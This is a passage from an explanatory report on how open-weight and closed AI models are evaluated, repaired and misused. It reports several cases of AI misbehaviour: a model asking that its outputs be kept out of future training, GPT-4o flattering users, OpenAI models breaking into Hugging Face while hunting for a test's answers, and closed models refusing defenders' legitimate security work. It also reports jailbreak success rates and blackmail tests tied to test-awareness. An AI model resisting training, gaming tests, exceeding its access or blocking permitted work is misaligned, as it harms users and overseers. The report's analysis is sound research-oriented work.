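The open release also left out the evidence that Højmark and Newman consider most important. They want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, but the finished weights don't include transcripts from training. OpenAI has found similar reasoning in one of its unreleased models by looking at examples from training. In some of them, the model asked for its outputs to be left out of future training. Outsiders could not have found these examples without OpenAI's permission.

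Britain's AISI did need the weights for one experiment, on the earlier GLM-5. Anthropic had used steering vectors to make models less aware that they were being tested, then measured how often they blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario. AISI repeated this with GLM-5 and also tried vectors made from unrelated pairs of texts, such as descriptions of where a book was placed. These changed the blackmail rate just as much, according to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. If so, a change in the rate does not show that awareness of the test caused it. Outsiders working on an open model thus found a possible flaw in a method that a closed developer uses.

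The security firm Irregular also ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check the findings, but it also gives the company a motive to look hard for flaws.

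These examiners were governments and specialised organisations, not the crowd of volunteers that Linus's Law describes. They concentrated on hacking, weapons and loss of control. CAISI's evaluation covered 41 software vulnerabilities and three mathematics competitions, but had no test for bias against groups of people. A university group could run the paired CV test on GLM-5.2 cheaply through a hosted service, so the cost of computing does not explain the omission. Governments and safety organisations may have had other priorities.

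Less prominent models may get less attention. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), commissioned by the cloud company Ubicloud, says that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". It says it is the first public safety study of these three models, to its authors' knowledge. That claim depends on what counts as a safety study, because three days later CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, which used two of the same models for comparison.

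### Paying people to look

OpenAI tried to attract more examiners when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It offered $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to people who found previously unreported flaws in the smaller model. That model can run in 16 GB of memory, so entrants did not need a university's computers. OpenAI suggested several subjects, including deception, sabotage and deliberately poor performance on tests. It also promised to publish a report and a set of test questions based on the findings it confirmed, so that other developers could check their own models.

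*Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes unusual faults in this model. The model pursued numerical targets at the expense of other instructions, and its reasoning got stuck in a loop. Faults like these could matter in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to free up half of a disk without deleting anything important might delete important files to reach the target.

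The later contest offered 25 times as much in prizes as OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT contest, so any improvement shouldn't be credited to open weights alone. A fair comparison would offer the same prizes for flaws in an open and a closed model of similar ability.

### What ordinary users look for

Most people who run open models are not paid to find faults. Many of them meet on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely read a sample of more than 120 much-discussed threads.

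Members wanted control, privacy and low running costs. One complained that a company had changed its service without notice and broken their work. Another estimated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Many also wanted models that refuse fewer requests, such as those for horror stories and erotic role-play, and saw little danger in misuse.

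Members did examine one another's claims. When someone posted impressive test scores, experienced members asked whether the author had picked favourable tests, or reported that the model had failed their own tests. Authors usually responded by running more tests or releasing a better version. One member measured how much worse a model became when its weights were rounded to fewer bits, and others added results for 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits. When a member who had trained a promising model could not afford to train larger versions, others donated the computing power.

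This looks a lot like Raymond's account of Linux, but members mostly worked on problems that affected them as users, such as poor performance, software that would not install and file formats that stopped working. In Lee and colleagues' account, the closest they came to discussing bias was complaining that open models contained less information than closed ones about other languages and cultures. A job applicant harmed by a model's bias is not one of its users and is unlikely to be on the forum.

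Lee and colleagues were not trying to count reports of bias, so they may have missed some in threads they did not read. They chose 23 of 56 topics for their relevance to questions about openness and adoption, and favoured posts with many comments. The sample ends in January 2025, before the release of the much larger GLM models.

Privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model at home, but it can also keep faults hidden. One member used a model in therapy and ran it locally to protect patients' privacy. If the model gives bad advice, neither its developer nor other therapists will find out unless the user reports it. The company behind a closed service can at least look for patterns in its own records, as far as its privacy rules allow.

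### Who receives a report

Someone who finds a fault in an open model may not know whom to tell. The hiring tool described earlier might involve a developer that trained the model, another company that fine-tuned it, a cloud company that runs it and the employer that wrote the instructions. NVIDIA, which hosts GLM-5.2, has its own link for reporting security problems and other concerns about the model. Outsiders can also write to Z.ai on the model's public discussion page on Hugging Face. One group used that page to submit a score, in a post titled *Add ResearchClawBench evaluation result*. A report to one of these places does not automatically reach the others.

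The developer of a closed model is easier to identify, but developers of open and closed models generally don't have to answer researchers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but this is separate from any duty to answer researchers. Even companies that explain how to report a flaw can ignore the reports. When TechCrunch asked Z.ai about SaferAI's findings, the company did not reply, according to The Next Web, which added that GLM-5.2 had come out without a safety framework.

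In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that borrows from software security. Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and would promise not to punish people who follow the rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

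The coordination centre would be especially useful for open models, because many companies can run copies or altered versions of the same one. It would also help with flaws that several developers' models share. If a paired test exposed a bias in one popular model, the centre could alert the companies that fine-tune it and the developers of similar models. Each would still have to decide whether to act. Reports of misuse need more care, because publishing them can also help attackers.

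### The risks of testing a closed service

People who test a closed model have to accept the company's terms, which may forbid the requests their tests require. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a company can identify users of its service and block them at any time. This is useful against criminals, but an automated filter may not be able to tell them from researchers. In 2024, the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of film stills. Midjourney suspended Southen's account during their investigation.

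A researcher may also worry about being sued for breach of contract, or prosecuted under laws against computer hacking. Researchers in the United States wanted to test employment websites for hiring discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court found that breaking those terms would not make the research a crime under the main American hacking law. The decision did not stop a website from closing the researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract.

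In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The promise protects researchers less if the company alone decides who is acting in good faith, so they also suggested that independent reviewers could help choose the researchers.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which places almost no restrictions on its use. A researcher with a copy can publish embarrassing results without risking access to the model. Other open models have stricter licences, and criminal law still applies, for example to anyone who generates illegal images as a test. The licence also covers only the model. To test a hiring tool that an employer has built with it, a researcher may have to submit fake job applications, and the employer's terms then matter as much as they would if the model were closed.

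## Do repairs reach the copies in use?

A repair helps only the people whose copy of the model changes. The developer of a closed model updates one service for everybody, whereas the developer of an open-weight model releases the repaired version as a new file. Each deployer can install that file, ignore it, or install it and later go back to the old version.

Repairs to open models can be lost at several stages, and the losses multiply. If half of the deployers hear of a repair, half of those install it, and a fifth of those later undo it without noticing, only one deployer in five ends up with a working repair. Zingg and colleagues point out that people who run a model offline may never get a notice.

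### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that many users noted the change and that AI experts and former executives raised concerns. Some users found that ChatGPT would support delusions.

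On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got that version back first, and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything.

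OpenAI had tested the update before launch, but not for flattery. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, as people often do when a chatbot agrees with them. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes together caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

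Outsiders could see the flattery in their own conversations, but they could not check this explanation, because they had neither the training signals nor the test results. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it admitted that it had explained too little about the changes in its release notes. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the company's first account as "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second as much more detailed (Willison 2025). After the rollback, anyone who wanted to compare the two versions of ChatGPT had to rely on saved conversations.

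The repair was also unusually easy, because OpenAI could go back to a recent version without the fault. If a model has been biased since its first release, the developer has no earlier version to restore and has to find a repair before distributing one.

### Removing Chinese censorship from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. On subjects that are politically sensitive in China, R1 often refused to answer or repeated the government's position. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek had trained the model to behave this way, and that its official app also had filters that interrupted or overwrote answers. Anyone who ran their own copy avoided the filters but not the effects of the training.

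Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, wanted to use R1 in its own products. According to eWeek, it said it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on this material, according to *R1dacted* (2025). It published the modified model in February 2025 as R1 1776. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's help or consent, because DeepSeek had released the weights under a licence that allows changes.

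Perplexity tested the repair on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and language models judged how often R1 1776 evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. The model card, Perplexity AI's *R1 1776*, describes the model as fully "uncensored" and reports that it did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning. These were the company's own tests, and the test of the repair measured evasion, so a model that answered every question with a different political slant could have passed it.

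Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, looked for censorship that a fixed list of questions might miss. They prefilled the model's reasoning with words that introduced a list of forbidden topics and let it continue. They then used each topic it listed to start another list. Finally, they gave the model six ordinary requests about each topic and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half of them.

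In a test on Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data is public, the method recovered 83% of the topics the model had been trained to refuse. Asking Tulu 3 directly for its forbidden topics recovered 77%. But the same direct question to a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 missed most of the political censorship that the new method exposed.

Rager and colleagues then examined the version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The repair worked at full precision, but when they rounded the weights to 8 bits, the model refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision version would discuss. The full-precision model described the protests when asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989. The rounded one skipped its reasoning and said it could not answer, as DeepSeek's version tended to do. Perplexity's training had apparently hidden the old behaviour without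 removing it.

Perplexity had made the same mistake in its own service. One of its engineers confirmed to the researchers that it had tested the full-precision model but was running a rounded one for customers. The company fixed this by 8 April 2025. Customers got the correction automatically, but people who had downloaded R1 1776 and rounded it themselves did not. The model's Hugging Face page lists 12 rounded versions of the full-size model, and Rager and colleagues did not test whether the censorship had returned in those.

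Outsiders made this repair, and other outsiders checked it and found a serious gap. All of this work depended on open weights, except the prefilling, which some closed services also allow. But R1 1776 changed nothing for people who used DeepSeek's app or kept the original weights.

### Whisper and the sentences nobody spoke

OpenAI released the weights of Whisper, its speech-to-text model, in September 2022 and also offers the model through its own service.

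In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody said. They used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In April and May 2023, they sent 13,140 short clips to OpenAI's service, twice each. The invented text usually differed between the two runs, so they used a program to find clips whose transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said, then checked those clips by hand.

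Whisper had invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Of the 312 transcripts with inventions, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or a false claim about someone's health. The real rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was the same both times.

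Whisper also invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of clips) than for other speakers (1.2%). People with aphasia pause for longer, and Whisper tends to invent text when there is no speech. The part of the model that writes the transcript works like a language model, so when the audio provides little information, it produces text that is merely likely. This is often a phrase that is common in online videos, such as "thank you for watching".

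Koenecke and colleagues found all this with only black-box access. When they sent the 187 clips to the service again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They had chosen the clips because Whisper failed on them, so some improvement was likely by chance. But the same clips had failed in 312 of 374 runs that spring, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The researchers credit updates that OpenAI made in late November, which customers of the service received without doing anything.

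People who run their own copies have benefited less. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (September 2026), Zolkepli tested three successive versions of Whisper published by OpenAI and two attempts by outsiders to repair them. The recordings in the first two tests contain no speech, so the correct transcript is empty.

| Version | Wrote words over 42 clips of quiet room noise | Wrote words over 4,421 real recordings without speech | Correctly transcribed phrases that were really spoken | Word errors in clear English |
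|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI large-v2 | 85.7% | about 100% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI large-v3 | 61.9% | about 100% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI turbo | 59.5% | about 100% | 68.0% | 3.5% |
| Turbo retrained by Mesolitica, a Malaysian group | 16.7% | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% |
| Large-v3 retrained by Zolkepli | 2.4% | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

These rates are not comparable with the 1.4% in the earlier study because nearly every clip in that study contained speech. They also depend heavily on the recordings and how the errors are counted. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech.

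Zolkepli also tested the models without some of the checks in OpenAI's own software, which can reject a doubtful transcript and try again. Many companies run Whisper on other software that lacks these checks. A company that uses only the weights also doesn't get the setting for skipping silences, one of OpenAI's improvements in late 2023.

The Mesolitica version shows how a repair can look better than it is. Its developers added recordings without speech to the training data, and the model then invented text much less often. By that measure alone, it was the best of the four existing versions. But it also became worse at transcribing real speech, and it left out 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase.

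Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on both kinds of example: recordings without speech, and synthetic recordings in which a voice actually says the phrases Whisper often invents. This reduced the inventions and improved the transcription of those phrases, but the model became slightly worse at clear English and its average error across 58 languages rose. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the model's internal activity without changing its weights. Inventions on recordings without speech fell from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. An earlier repair, *Calm-Whisper* (2025), reportedly cut inventions by more than 80% with no such loss.

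So outsiders have produced several partial repairs, as supporters of open models would expect. Yet people were still downloading the unrepaired large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month in September 2026, nearly three years after its release. NVIDIA's newer Parakeet had about 568,000 downloads. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one company's servers may fetch the same file every day, while a copy installed in 2023 and never replaced does not appear in the monthly count. Nobody has published a count of the versions in use. Still, the figures show that many people continue to choose a version with a well-known fault.

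They may have good reasons. Whisper handles 99 languages and Parakeet only 25, nearly all of them European. Whisper also copes well with speakers who switch languages mid-sentence. SeamlessM4T is more accurate than Whisper in many languages, but its licence doesn't allow commercial use, and Whisper's does.

The fault may also spread to other models, because several developers have used Whisper's transcripts as training data. They usually filter out the invented passages first. Zolkepli argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because the new model gets no training examples in which the right answer is to write nothing. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, which was trained on Whisper's transcripts, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

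### A repaired Whisper in the doctor's office

OpenAI advised against using Whisper for important decisions, but it could not stop hospitals from using tools built on the model. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool to transcribe and summarise conversations with patients (Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.

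Nabla replied that it knew about the invented text and had spent three years and $5 million on its own version, trained on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. It then ran this version on the 187 clips from the study. Nabla (2024) reports that reviewers checked the transcripts against the speakers' words three separate times and found no invented text.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Nabla ran the test itself, on clips in which people mostly retell fairy tales or describe pictures. OpenAI's own service had failed on only 12 of the same clips ten months earlier. A better test would compare transcripts of real appointments with the recordings, but Nabla told the Associated Press that it erases the recordings to protect patients' data. Doctors have to review and approve each note, so they may catch some invented text from memory.

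Nabla could make this repair because it had Whisper's weights. But the improved model is proprietary, so only Nabla's customers get the repair. If a hospital builds a tool from the original Whisper, the tool will still have the fault unless the hospital pays for a similar project or adopts one of the published methods.

### Why small repairs can come undone

Developers of large models rarely fix a fault by retraining from scratch. Even the small OPEN-1B took almost a month to train, and DeepSeek-R1 has about 400 times as many weights. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders could not retrain it. Correcting a dataset also does not repair models already trained on it, as the LAION-5B case showed.

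Most repairs are therefore light changes to a finished model, and deployers can accidentally undo them with later changes. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. They also note that some attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

A repair to a hiring model might last longer than the safeguards in these studies, but employers can't assume so, because R1 1776's old bias came back after rounding alone. An employer that rounds a corrected CV-scoring model to fit its server and fine-tunes it on its own records should repeat the paired test on the final version. If the repair works by editing activations, as in the hiring experiment, the employer also has to install the code that makes the edit. Copying only the weights to another server will bring the bias back.

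### When a closed model changes again

A closed developer can spread a new fault as fast as a repair. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users in two days. If a company had checked ChatGPT's answers for flattery on 23 April, its result would have been out of date by the weekend, with no announcement of the change.

This can also undo a customer's own repair. Suppose an employer has found instructions that make a closed model treat paired CVs equally. The instructions may stop working when the developer replaces the model, and the employer will not know unless it tests again. An employer that corrected the bias through OpenAI's fine-tuning service will not be able to train a later model the same way once the service stops accepting new training jobs.

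Zingg and colleagues note that customers also have to trust a service to run the model it advertises, since they can check only by comparing its answers with those they expect. Perplexity's customers had no direct way to see that they were using a rounded model. A closed model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its faults. In 2026, the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which suddenly restricted who could use them.

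Some closed services reduce these problems by letting customers stay on a dated version for a while, which gives them time to test the replacement. An employer with an open-weight model can keep the exact file that passed its test for as long as it likes, but that file will still contain any fault the test missed.

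## Can misuse of open models be seen and stopped?

An employer with an exact copy of a CV-scoring model can test it for bias at any time, because the bias shows in how the model responds to a given input. Misuse depends on who is asking and why, so the evidence of it is in the requests and in what people do with the answers. If a model finds a security hole in a browser, it gives the same answer to a programmer who will fix the hole and a thief who will exploit it. Someone with the weights can test whether the model is able to find such holes and how readily it refuses suspicious requests, but can't tell from the weights whether anyone has misused it, because the programmer's copy and the thief's are identical.

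The developer of a closed model can see the requests users send, because they all arrive at its servers. When someone runs an open model on their own hardware, nobody else can see the requests, so investigators have to infer misuse from whatever becomes public.

### What a closed provider can see

The provider of a closed model logs what each account asks and what the model replies. Automated filters screen this traffic for signs of misuse, and staff may read flagged conversations. The provider can then refuse a request, or limit or close the account. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut accounts down, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Neither screening nor account closure works on a model that someone has downloaded.

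Screening conversations for misuse is difficult because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. If its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag 90 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. Staff will then have to read about 110 innocent conversations for every malicious one. A stricter filter would catch more malicious conversations but also flag more innocent ones.

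OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, shows that a provider can learn a lot this way and still miss a lot. It describes a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help planning a covert online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with status reports to edit, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead. The status reports also described a large operation to intimidate overseas critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI closed the account.

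The refusal did not stop the campaign, because the people running it had other tools whose logs OpenAI could not read. OpenAI found out mainly because one participant used ChatGPT as a sort of work diary. If that person had kept the diary in a text file, OpenAI would have known about one refused request but not what followed.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. OpenAI could read this diary because it can read any customer's conversations, including those about illnesses, divorces and trade secrets. The therapist on r/LocalLLaMA ran a model at home to protect patients from this kind of access. A provider can limit the intrusion, for instance by deleting logs early or letting staff see only flagged conversations, but each limit makes a slow or well-disguised operation harder to spot.

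### Exposed servers and recovered attack tools

Some privately run models are visible from outside because their owners have left them open to the internet. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, accepts requests only from that computer unless the owner changes a setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on a 293-day scan for computers whose owners had changed it. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, a firm that maps the internet, recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 computers in 130 countries. The computers' replies also listed the models they held and what those models could do.

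| Finding | Computers |
|---|---|
| Seen only once | 36% |
| Seen more than 100 times | 13% (nearly 76% of all sightings) |
| Able to use tools, such as running code | Over 48% |
| Able to process images | 22% |
| On the largest cloud companies' networks | 32% |
| On home or telecom networks | 32% |
| Running standard "uncensored" instructions | At least 201 |

The total of 175,108 overstates how many such servers are running at any moment. About 23,000 stayed online persistently, and a home computer whose internet address changes may have been counted more than once.

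The survey measures how many computers strangers could misuse, but it provides little evidence of actual misuse because the scans did not record what anyone asked these models to do. The closest it comes to evidence of intent is the 201 machines with instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about one in 870, though SentinelLABS calls the count a minimum because many computers did not reveal their instructions. Some of those owners may only have wanted the horror stories and role-play that members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about not getting.

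SentinelLABS is more worried about misuse by outsiders than by the servers' owners. A criminal who finds an open server can use it to write spam or phishing messages without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. If the model can also run code or read private files, an outsider may be able to use it for that too.

Whether misuse can be stopped depends on where the computer is. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but nobody can do that to a computer in someone's home. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines, so it may be hard even to work out whom to warn. The survey also could not detect anyone who kept Ollama's default setting, so it would miss a person who means harm and takes ordinary care.

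Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's program and find the name of the AI model inside. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware, aimed at government officials, that sent prompts to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face could in principle check its records and cancel the access keys. An open-weight model is therefore as easy to monitor as a closed one when a company hosts it and checks how it is used.

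Investigators can also misread a program they recover. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). The program used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. ESET could see from the code which model the program called, but not who had written it or why.

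### Models made to depict real people

Public repositories are the best place to observe people misusing image generators to depict particular real people, because those who modify the models share them there. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted these modified models. They analysed descriptions, tags and download counts on two websites, Civitai and Hugging Face, but did not run the models.

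Researchers found almost 35,000 models for generating images of specific people, most of them on Civitai. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Their targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many of the descriptions indicated that the models were meant for making sexual images without the person's consent.

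This is direct evidence that people adapt open models for abuse on a large scale, which no count of exposed servers can provide. But downloads don't measure use, since one person may download a model several times and never use it, while another makes thousands of images from a single download. The count also misses anyone who adapts a model at home to depict a classmate and doesn't share it.

The websites' rules already prohibited many of these models when the researchers counted them. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai went further in May 2025 and banned all models of real people. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had since uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. A repository can make abusive models harder to find, which probably matters for casual users, but it can't remove the copies people already have.

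In its 2024 report, NTIA judged that open models had increased the risk from sexual images of children and from intimate images made without consent, compared with both closed models and older technology. Making a realistic fake once took considerable skill and time with photo-editing software. Open models made it quick and easy, and the volume of images threatened to overwhelm police and online platforms' moderators. Providers of closed models could more easily restrict such requests. NTIA wrote that open models produced most of this material, but gave no count. It acknowledged that the best-known case so far, the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift in early 2024, came from a closed model.

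NTIA thought, however, that open models might not add much to the danger of political deepfakes, since people could already make them with closed models. For example, somebody had used a proprietary voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in calls that discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting.

Measurements since then show rapid growth in abusive material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but hardly all of it. The figures confirm NTIA's fear about volume, but they can't be used to test its claim about the source. They don't show how many of the videos came from open models, because a finished video usually carries no reliable sign of which model made it.

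### Grok

The same abuse can happen through a closed service. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women and girls to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often in reply to the victim.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at the requests, and its definition covered swimwear and underwear. The three million therefore include pictures that were already revealing and some whose subjects may have agreed, though even if only a small share were abusive, that would be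 a lot of abuse in 11 days.

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying users to generate images through Grok's public replies. On 14 January, it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British regulator, had begun investigating X. In February, Reuters reported that Grok still produced such images in some of its reporters' tests, even when the reporters said the subject had not consented.

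So xAI took about 16 days to partly block abuse that anyone reading X could see from the start. A closed provider that wants to stop abuse can do so much faster, so technology doesn't explain the delay, and it took public anger and regulators to make xAI act. But governments knew which company to order, and because Grok's weights were closed, xAI could change every user's version at once. No such order could reach the people who had downloaded the models in the Oxford study.

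### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Hacking became the main test of these arguments in the second half of 2026. Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company gave selected partners access first and held the weights back for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

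Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring depend on whoever runs the model, so only the training comes with a downloaded copy.

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working cyberattacks without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had first done about five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

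Anthropic sells a competing product, so it benefits if governments or customers decide that models like GLM-5.3 are dangerous. But others support its claim about the model's ability. CAISI had described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations 12 days earlier. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting a scenario as completed after one success is a lenient test of reliability, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one.

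Anthropic made the comparison of safeguards, and every party to the dispute has a commercial interest in it. Open weights are an advantage here because anyone with a suitable server could repeat the GLM-5.3 half of the comparison.

Supporters of open models saw the warnings as lobbying. In July, before GLM-5.3 appeared, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He added that there was no reason to stop American models from doing tasks that Chinese models did without difficulty. One of his examples was a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE noted that this was one user's account, not a recognised test.

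The evidence that GLM-5.3 can help defenders is better, though it comes from Z.ai. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company reported using the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects and rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity. Some had been in the code for about 40 years. Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them, and the figures do not include how many were fixed.

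Anthropic had made a similar argument for its own model. It gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it widely. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Both companies gave defenders a head start, but Anthropic kept control of who had its model. Z.ai gave everybody its own model after two weeks, arguing that smaller security teams should also have advanced tools.

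### Defenders whom closed models turned away

In July 2026, an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's computer network, which tested this argument. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring, which uses language models to pick out serious alarms, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events.

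The investigators first tried leading closed models through commercial services. These were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Reconstructing the attack meant submitting the attacker's real commands, and the services' filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It also did not have to send stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company.

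The attack came from models made by OpenAI, a closed developer. Hugging Face had not identified the model responsible from its records of the attack when it published its account on 16 July. It was soon working with OpenAI on an investigation, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported. OpenAI's models had broken in by accident while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Nobody had set out to misuse them, so the incident is weak evidence about what criminals could do with open or closed models. But it shows that keeping a model's weights private is not enough to keep the model under control.

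*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team that had the same trouble. Its request for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker set off Fable 5's safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the team's security requests. *when guardrails go wrong* concludes from Hugging Face's experience that open models make cyber defence easier.

Hugging Face advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed services. This restraint makes its account more credible, because Hugging Face distributes open models and would gain from a broader conclusion.

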